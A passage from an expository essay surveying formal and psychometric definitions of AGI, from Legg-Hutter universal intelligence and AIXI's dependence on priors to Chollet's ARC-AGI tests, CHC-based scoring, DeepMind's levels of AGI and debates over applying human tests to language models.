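| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

With the first pair of values, X has weight 1/4 and Y has weight 1/32. A's total is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or 0.228, and B's is 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32, or 0.156. On another reference machine, Y might be the simple environment and X the complicated one. B's total would then be 0.266 and A's 0.053, although neither agent has changed.

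A theorem limits the effect of the choice of machine, but the limit is loose. One machine can imitate another using a compiler, a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters any K by at most that length. But K is in an exponent, so even a tiny compiler of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they found that their ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

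In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any rule of behavior that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", almost whatever happens. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives its hypotheses before it has seen anything, and the reference machine determines AIXI's prior. For each rule, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward after the agent first breaks it.

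The trap works because AIXI never gathers evidence against it. As long as AIXI obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations, so their relative weights don't change. Suppose the punishing environment starts with 100 times the weight of everything else. If AIXI disobeys, it expects to get nothing with probability 100/101 and at most 1 otherwise, which is worth less than 0.01. It will therefore obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a string of zeros and ones, where a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a rule that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

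An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score almost as low as any agent can when measured with another. One can also rig the measure against a fixed AIXI by giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. By a similar construction, any computable behavior, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score when measured with some reference machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI and helped invent the measure, concluded with Leike that AIXI is only "a relative theory".

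Such perverse machines are hard to rule out in general, even if nobody would use them. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they can't say in general what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller compared how easily machines imitate one another, hoping that some would stand out as basic, but proved that this method gives no answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the objection that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Requiring short compilers may not exclude many perverse machines either, since Leike and Hutter estimate that the compilers for a dogmatic machine can be fairly short if it enforces a simple rule, such as "do nothing".

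Another reply is to repair the agent. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. It would eventually disobey and discover that nothing terrible happens. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent called BayesExp that eventually performs well on average whatever the reference machine. However, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous, so it may fall into a trap if the environment contains real ones.

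Exploration also doesn't free the measure from its dependence on the reference machine, because whoever calculates Υ still has to pick a machine before weighting the environments. In practice, these results probably matter less than they seem to. An agent that does well in nearly all the environments people can think of will score higher than Deep Blue on any reference machine that nobody has rigged. But "nobody has rigged" is an informal condition, and for two agents with different strengths, like A and B, an ordinary choice of machine may determine which scores higher. Muehlhauser had to say which environments people care about. Legg and Hutter hoped to settle this choice mathematically, but their definition settles only part of it.

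### Measures that a computer can run

Some researchers have looked for a usable version of the measure. The obvious step is to replace K with a kind of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo did this in his C-Test, a set of puzzles much like those in an IQ test. In one puzzle, which has a complexity of 9, people have to find the letter that follows a, d, g, j, which is m. In a harder one, with a complexity of 14, they have to continue the sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d. People took the test and the results looked reasonable. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that no other formal definition had yet led to a usable test, but they objected that someone who completes a sequence only observes and doesn't act.

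In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor in *Measuring Universal Intelligence*. They wanted an "anytime" test for any system, whether slow or fast, dull or brilliant. An examiner could stop the test at any moment and get an estimate, and more time would improve it. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes early versions that compared AI algorithms with humans. Such tests are less general than Υ because they can only sample from its infinite set of environments and because their designers still have to choose how to describe those environments.

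### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that Legg and Hutter measured the wrong thing. He considers skill, however broad, to be a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. If an engineer studies a puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the solution shows the engineer's intelligence, not the program's.

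According to Chollet, developers can give a system skill in two ways. They can build in their own knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or train the system on enormous amounts of data. He describes a simple lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, this table could master any video game while barely generalizing. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2, practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

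Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new ability a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. The *scope* is the range of tasks on which the system is judged. *Priors* are what the system knows about the tasks before it starts, and *experience* is the practice it gets. *Generalization difficulty* is how much the test situations differ from those in practice. Roughly, each task adds to the score in proportion to the skill the system reaches multiplied by the generalization difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience. If two students start with the same knowledge and get the same lessons, the one who can do more at the end is more intelligent by this definition.

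Chollet's formal model separates the learner from what it has learned. During training, the system produces a "skill program" for the task, gets feedback, and produces a better one. During evaluation, the skill program handles new situations without the system that wrote it. This is an odd way to run an exam, since people keep learning while they take one, but Chollet says it is only meant to measure what a system has learned at a given moment.

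Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single scale for all possible agents. He argues that human intelligence is general in roughly the way physical fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot live on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. Chollet thinks researchers should measure machines against humans, because every measure needs a scope and the only one people understand well is their own. This gives up the universality Legg and Hutter wanted, but makes explicit a choice that they had made implicitly through the reference machine.

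Chollet's formal definition does not escape their other difficulties. He too assumes a fixed reference machine and measures information by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate his formula for a real system either. Some doubt that its central term can be measured at all. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reports that its writer had never heard of anyone measuring generalization. Chollet wanted a definition that would help people design better tests, and he does not claim to have found the one true definition, so it is fair to judge his by the tests it leads to.

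### From the definition to the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To control for priors, as the definition requires, the puzzles require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have insides and outsides. They use no words or familiar symbols. The solver gets only a handful of examples, which limits experience, and has to generalize because every puzzle has its own rule.

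The puzzles stayed difficult for AI for several years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts that 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020. The winning program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fit. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 percent by continuing to train on each puzzle while solving it. Around the same time, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also made rapid progress. The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals.

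High scores then became hard to interpret, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. In Chollet's terms, the developer is buying skill with experience. The foundation believes this has happened, by design or by accident. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, which called the number 3 green while reasoning about a grid. That is the correct color code for ARC, but nobody had told the model the code or mentioned ARC. *PotARCin* (2026) also notes that ARC-AGI-1 is nearly saturated, and examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

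ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must work out how the game works and what counts as winning. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it measures efficiency by counting actions. To score a level, it divides the human's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. If a person takes 10 actions, a machine that takes 100 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent, and one that takes 20 gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

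Counting actions is an unusually clear way to decide which resources matter, although the foundation admits that the choice is opinionated. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for an hour and use a lot of electricity between two moves without losing a point. This makes sense if intelligence is about learning from little experience, but someone who cares about the cost of the work would want a different score.

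The foundation also had to choose how to set the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed that level and used someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline is higher than the average participant's performance.

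At release, months before GPT-6 Astra, the best of the leading models was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 percent. The official figures are for models without a special harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember, see and use. Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games, but it stayed at 0 on another. The foundation reasonably attributes the improvement to the people who built the harness.

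None of the ARC-AGI tests calculates Chollet's formula. He and his colleagues designed them as operational definitions, using the formula mainly to decide what to hold fixed. The foundation expects to need new versions as machines improve, and calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target. If a machine matched people on every ARC-AGI-3 game, that would show it can learn short, unfamiliar games as efficiently as they do, but not whether it could learn a trade that takes years.

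### "The Relativity of AGI"

A more recent paper, *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), uses mathematics against the whole idea of AGI. It argues that calling a system AGI without further detail is undefined rather than false. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources. To qualify, the agent must meet nine conditions, which include succeeding on most tasks drawn from the distribution, learning new ones within its budget, benefiting from earlier experience, and remaining reliable when a task changes slightly.

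From this Majumdar derives that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. Majumdar proves this by taking one task the agent does well and one it does badly, then comparing a world that contains only the first with a world that contains only the second. The proof is correct, but it mainly shows that the definition is too permissive. If the pass marks were set suitably, a chess program could meet the breadth requirement in a world that contained only chess. A single task is not a wide range in the informal sense, but Majumdar's definition has no condition that excludes such a distribution.

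Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent lose its AGI status, but his proof doesn't establish this. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail 5 percent of the time. The proof shifts probability to a task the agent fails, but it has to shift more than 5 percent. An agent that already fails 4.9 percent of the time could lose its status after a much smaller change, but that is true of any test with a pass mark. The proof of a similar theorem about robustness works only if the definition allows no failures, and his conditions explicitly allow some.

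Majumdar's most dramatic result is that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, so an examiner can run an agent on a task until its budget runs out and look at the result. The examiner can try every task if the list is finite, or a sample if it is infinite. Even if the theorem did apply, it would only exclude a method that works for every possible agent. People often prove that a particular program will stop, for example, although no method can decide this for every program.

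The argument still supports the modest point that generality is always relative to some range of tasks, which Chollet had already made in 2019. The informal notion keeps its meaning, because "across a wide range of tasks" vaguely describes a distribution, and a vague description can still settle many cases. Deep Blue, for instance, fails under any mix of tasks that resembles what people do. The exact mix matters when a system is very good at some common tasks and very bad at others. Majumdar is right that two people can disagree about whether such a system is AGI while agreeing about everything it does, and they would do better to say which tasks they mean.

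### What the formulas leave out

Formalization gave researchers things that an informal definition could not. They have theorems about what an ideal agent would do, and a model agent, AIXI, that is exact enough for other people to reason about, including in arguments about safety. They can also use proofs to find flaws in the definition itself, which they could not do with a phrase like "a variety of complex problems". Legg and Hutter wrote that because their definition was precise, criticism of it could be precise too, and eight years later Leike and Hutter proved exactly how the definition depends on an arbitrary choice.

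But the formula for Υ doesn't specify a human level. Legg and Hutter discuss a series of agents, from one that acts at random to AIXI, but give no score for a human. They expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialized for human sensory input. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If so, a machine could surpass people on Υ and still be unable to keep a firm's accounts. Chollet's formula doesn't specify a human level either. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, which the foundation set by inviting people to a testing center in San Francisco and counting their moves.

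## The case for measuring machines against human mental abilities

ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people on one kind of task. Psychologists have compared people with one another on many kinds of tasks for more than a century. Some AI researchers accept the informal definition of AGI as roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, but think it lacks an instrument to measure that ability and that the psychologists' work supplies one.

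*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure AI against human mental abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence the paper uses.

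### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Anyone who wants to test a wide range of abilities has to decide which abilities there are. Psychologists do this by giving many people many tests and seeing which scores correlate. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, maze-solving and mental rotation. Those who know a lot of words will probably know a lot of history too, but vocabulary scores may be much less useful for predicting maze scores. A psychologist might conclude that vocabulary and history depend on one underlying ability, and mazes and rotation on another. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such groups in a large table of scores.

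The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, summarizes a century of these studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that John Carroll surveyed them in 1993 and arranged human abilities in three layers, building on earlier work by Raymond Cattell. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as remembering which things belong together. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, which reflects that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests have followed this scheme over the past three decades.

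Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from CHC instead of inventing one. The list comes from data about people, which is an advantage when the standard is a person.

The list also leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has, because factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. Everyone would get full marks on a test of this, so the scores would not correlate with anything, and the ability would never appear in the theory, even though a machine might lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to fill some of these gaps themselves, for example by asking whether a video shows something physically impossible.

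### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and count a system as AGI when it scores 100. The table gives one of their tasks for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
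| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story draft from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
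| Visual processing | Find the way to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The standard is one well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them, so a system does not need to be both a surgeon and a tax lawyer. The standard is still demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 describes someone who has mastered all the areas they test, which is more than having a college degree. But a system gets no extra points for exceeding the standard in any area. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On the CHC-based scale, Astra could get no more than the 10 points for mathematics that GPT-5 already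 has. This cap makes sense in a definition of human-level ability, because without it a brilliant mathematician with no memory could make up the missing points with more mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure a system's mental abilities, not its motors and sensors. A system could therefore score 100 without being able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

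Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. If a developer trains a model on the known questions, or the questions become too easy, an examiner can use better ones without changing the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, has had to replace its puzzles as machines improved. Specifying tasks also means that examiners have to use their judgment. Some task descriptions are more exact than others, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores for the same system. Measurement under their operational definition is therefore rather inexact, even though the passing mark is exact.

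GPT-5's most striking result is its zero for long-term memory storage. A user can tell the model about a story draft today and ask about it tomorrow in a new conversation, and the model will not remember it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it cannot keep learning from use. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors. He and Laura Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but they think memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models.

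In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would score higher with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but would not reach 100.

A numerical scale allows a kind of forecast that Hayes, Uther and Bundy would not make about human-level AI in general. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. People will be able to check the forecast if they can agree on the grading. The threshold is strict, because a model that scores 95 has lost only five points in all and so must have at least half marks in every ability.

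### What the total conceals

GPT-5's ten scores, each out of 10, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. People could draw different conclusions from these results. The sum is 57 out of 100, which suggests that GPT-5 is a little more than halfway to AGI. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, is 0 because one score is 0, and this suggests that GPT-5 has made no progress. The two perfect scores suggest that it has already reached human level in two respects.

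Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could have a total score of 90 while scoring zero for long-term memory storage. Such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare the mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati thinks the total should reflect this. A sum lets a strength make up for a weakness, so he proposes a family of averages in which an exponent p controls how much it can. For two abilities with scores a and b, the average is ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p). When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. The following example compares a balanced system with an uneven one.

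| Kind of average | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score (p → −∞) | 50 | 10 |

Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58, the total in an earlier version of the scores, to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. He finds it encouraging that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 or 18 percent, depending on the version of the model. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an adult's abilities are different quantities and have no particular reason to match.

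The zero also creates a technical problem. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the true value is 0, because he replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of the human level. Calculated from the published row of scores, the geometric mean is 15 with that floor and 39 with a floor of one percent. Nobody can measure memory accurately enough to tell these two floors apart, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary. The same sensitivity makes small improvements look very large. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only on long-term memory storage, where it scores 30 percent. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55.

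Averages of this kind also give odd results for people. A blind historian would get 0 for visual processing, so a geometric mean would give her 0 for general intelligence. Someone who couldn't form new memories would also get 0, although amnesia damages a person's general competence far more than blindness does. A formula that weights all ten abilities equally can't reflect this difference, however heavily it penalizes low scores.

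The abilities could be given different weights, but there is no agreed way to choose them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices. Because GPT-5 has full marks for two abilities and none for another, different weights could give it any total from 0 to 100. Dividing up the abilities differently also changes the result. Working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval are three of the ten abilities, and counting them as one, scored at their average, would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 65.

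The problem remains even when the weights are left unstated. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Averaging the scores on all the questions counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, though few people would argue that legal knowledge is a better sign of general intelligence.

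The method of combining the scores doesn't affect what Hendrycks and colleagues count as AGI. The sum, the geometric mean and the lowest score all reach 100 only when every ability is at 100, and so does any weighted average that includes every ability. People who prefer different methods can therefore agree on when a system has reached AGI, but they will disagree on when it is halfway there, because that depends on the method.

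### Grades of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) present a Google DeepMind framework that does not combine a system's abilities into a single score. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should judge what a system can do, not how it does it. They reject definitions that require a machine to have replaced workers, because laws or public opinion might keep a capable machine out of the workplace. They also want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically.

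Morris and colleagues arrange systems in a grid, with performance levels as rows and narrow and general as columns. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and an Exceptional system, which they originally called Virtuoso, reaches the 99th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* defines the top grade, Superhuman, as performance that exceeds all humans.

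The comparison is with skilled adults, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, and its translations presumably only with those of people who know both languages. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they ranked as Emerging AGI.

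The grid shows that several people who appear to disagree are using "AGI" for different grades. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI fits Emerging AGI. Legg's machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI. Asking which grade each speaker means will resolve some of their arguments.

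But Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks for placing a system on the grid, and they acknowledge that nobody can classify a system unambiguously without a standard set. A system could also satisfy "most" by being Expert at 60 percent of tasks, yet be hopeless at the rest. They partly guard against this by requiring a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. That requirement would probably rule out a system with amnesia, but not one with some other weakness.

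### Collecting the human results

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind also included Morris and Legg, tried to provide a way to measure machines against human mental abilities. They argue that earlier efforts, including the CHC-based one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues judge whether a model can do what a well-educated adult can do, whereas Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to a large sample of adults and compare the results.

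They start from a different list of ten abilities, based on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as test scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as how sure one is of an answer, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The last two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

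Both lists contain ten abilities, but they overlap only in part. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed a tenth of the total each. Burnell and colleagues include neither, and would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also treat attention and social cognition as separate abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several others. Both groups based their lists on the science of human cognition, so the differences evidently reflect a good deal of judgment by the researchers.

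In the first of three stages of testing, examiners would give the system many private tasks for each ability. The tasks would vary in format, because a model may happen to be good at multiple-choice questions, and in difficulty, because some things that are easy for people are hard for machines. An independent group would check both the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, people do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high school degree. Burnell and colleagues set this minimum because people usually develop the knowledge needed for real work through schooling.

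For each ability, the examiners then work out what percentage of the people the system beat. They do not combine the ten results. A system below the median in even one ability has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten should do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not require a system to beat the best person, partly because the top score in a sample is hard to estimate reliably.

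They describe a system above the median in all ten abilities as matching at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but not of all ten together. With two unrelated abilities, a system exactly at the median in both would beat only a quarter of people at both, because half of the people it beat at one would beat it at the other. Human abilities are related, so the real figure would be higher than this reasoning gives, but still below half.

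The plan is more careful than any earlier one, but many of the tests it needs do not exist yet. Good private tests are scarce, and Burnell and colleagues find especially large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The gap in learning is the most serious, because under several definitions, including Chollet's, intelligence is mostly the ability to learn.

### Whether human tests work on machines

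Both approaches assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Sühr and colleagues think this is often a mistake. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the reading would not mean what it means in a person. They suspect that an IQ score for a language model may be equally hard to interpret. One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so the two positions may be closer than they sound.

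The argument in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) starts from how psychologists make a test. They check that it gives consistent results and measures what it is supposed to measure, using a sample of people who resemble those who will later take it. These checks don't show whether the test works for anyone outside that population. Nobody would use a college entrance exam to judge a six-year-old's reasoning, for instance.

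Sühr and colleagues express the point in a simple model, in which the score on a question is

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the test-taker's true level of the ability, λ is how strongly the question depends on that ability, α is a constant that makes the question easier or harder for everyone, and ε is chance. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ξ have the same probability of getting each score, regardless of their group. If λ or α differs between people and machines, equal scores do not indicate equal ability.

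Repeating a list of words shows how this could happen. A person has to hold the list in working memory, and limits on working memory also affect how well people reason and learn. A language model has the list in its input, so repeating it may be closer to copying. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for reasoning.

Low scores can mislead in the same way. Khoja and Hiscott report that language models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. When someone describes the shapes in words, the best models gain 15 to 40 points and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse. Because machines don't see shapes as effortlessly as people do, their scores on these reasoning tests partly reflect how well they see. GPT-5's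 poor vision lowers its score for visual processing, and probably also its scores for reasoning, working memory and speed.

Psychologists could in principle measure how much λ differs by giving the questions to a representative sample of machines, but it is unclear what would count as one. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 language models, many of them variations on a few originals. Krakauer adds that developers build each new model to improve on the last, train models on much of the same text, and aim for high scores on known tests. Test results will then rise and fall together for reasons that have little to do with any shared mental ability.

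The strongest evidence against using human tests on machines concerns personality and attitudes. Sühr and colleagues point out, for example, that a model which gives the same answer to every question on a personality test can score near the human average, because some questions are worded in the opposite direction and the answers cancel out. Hendrycks and colleagues have a fairly good reply for many of their tasks, though they do not spell it out, which is that no comparable trick lets a model recall yesterday's story. If it recalls the story correctly, it can recall stories, whatever is happening inside it. This reply fits the principle of judging capabilities and not processes, and it doesn't require any hidden trait that machines share with people.

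The reply covers only the tasks that examiners set. Examiners want to infer from a few dozen tasks that a system can handle thousands of others. They can do this for people because psychologists have spent decades showing which test results predict which others. For machines, the same inference is a guess until someone checks it. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank similar models reliably, but they warn that a comparison between a model and a group of people on one task may not hold on another. This is a serious problem for a definition of AGI that consists of such comparisons.

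The obvious remedy is to rebuild the tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends keeping the purpose of a human test while dropping its wording and anything that assumes the test-taker has a body or a life story. Researchers should also write several versions of each question. If a model does well on the familiar version and badly on the others, it has probably seen the familiar one in training. Burnell and colleagues already plan for much of this with their private tasks and varied formats. Neither change shows that the tasks measure the same ability in humans and machines, but they would expose some cases where the tasks clearly do not.

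### Tools and workarounds

People who measure abilities also have to decide what belongs to the system. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread an entire project at the start of each session, and one that misremembers facts can search the internet. Both may look like good memory. They argue that this apparent memory is brittle, because rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

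Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and a model without its tools may behave quite differently from the product people use. They admit that, under this approach, someone with a calculator would count as more intelligent than the same person without one, and a test of historical knowledge would become a test of searching if the system could look up the answers. At a minimum, they would require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

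A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of harness. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who keep their train of thought without help. But someone who wanted to know whether the model could remember on its own would prefer the lower score.

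Which of the two groups is right seems to depend on why someone is measuring. An engineer looking for a weakness should test the system without tools, and a company that wants to know what a product can do should test it with them. Testing with tools fits the informal definition of AGI better, because that definition is about what a system does. If a workaround succeeded everywhere that memory succeeds, including on tasks that take months, there would be little reason to call it a contortion. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that today's workarounds fail on long tasks than when they treat workarounds as suspect in themselves.

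It is unclear whether a perfect score would be enough for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict which jobs machines will take over, and Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still have to find out how each ability relates to real-world performance. Todd doubts that a score of 100 would amount to AGI, since some of the missing abilities will be hard to test. He says the models of 2026 were worse than almost anyone at some tasks, including managing projects that take more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

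## The case for defining AGI by the work it can do

Someone who has measured a machine's mental abilities still has to guess which jobs it could do. An economic definition avoids the guess because it is based on the work itself. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", not whether it can think.

The main argument for this approach is that most people care mainly about the work machines can do. A receptionist may have no opinion on whether machines can reason, but she wants to know whether one can do her job, and so does a government that depends on taxing her wages. Jobs also require abilities that tests leave out. An accountant remembers what a client said in March, notices that a receipt looks odd, and knows when a problem is serious enough for a phone call. Psychologists may have no separate test for any of these abilities,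 but a machine would need them to keep the client.

People also already know how to check work. Employers decide all the time whether someone does a job well enough to keep it, and they don't need a theory of intelligence to do it.

### The employment test

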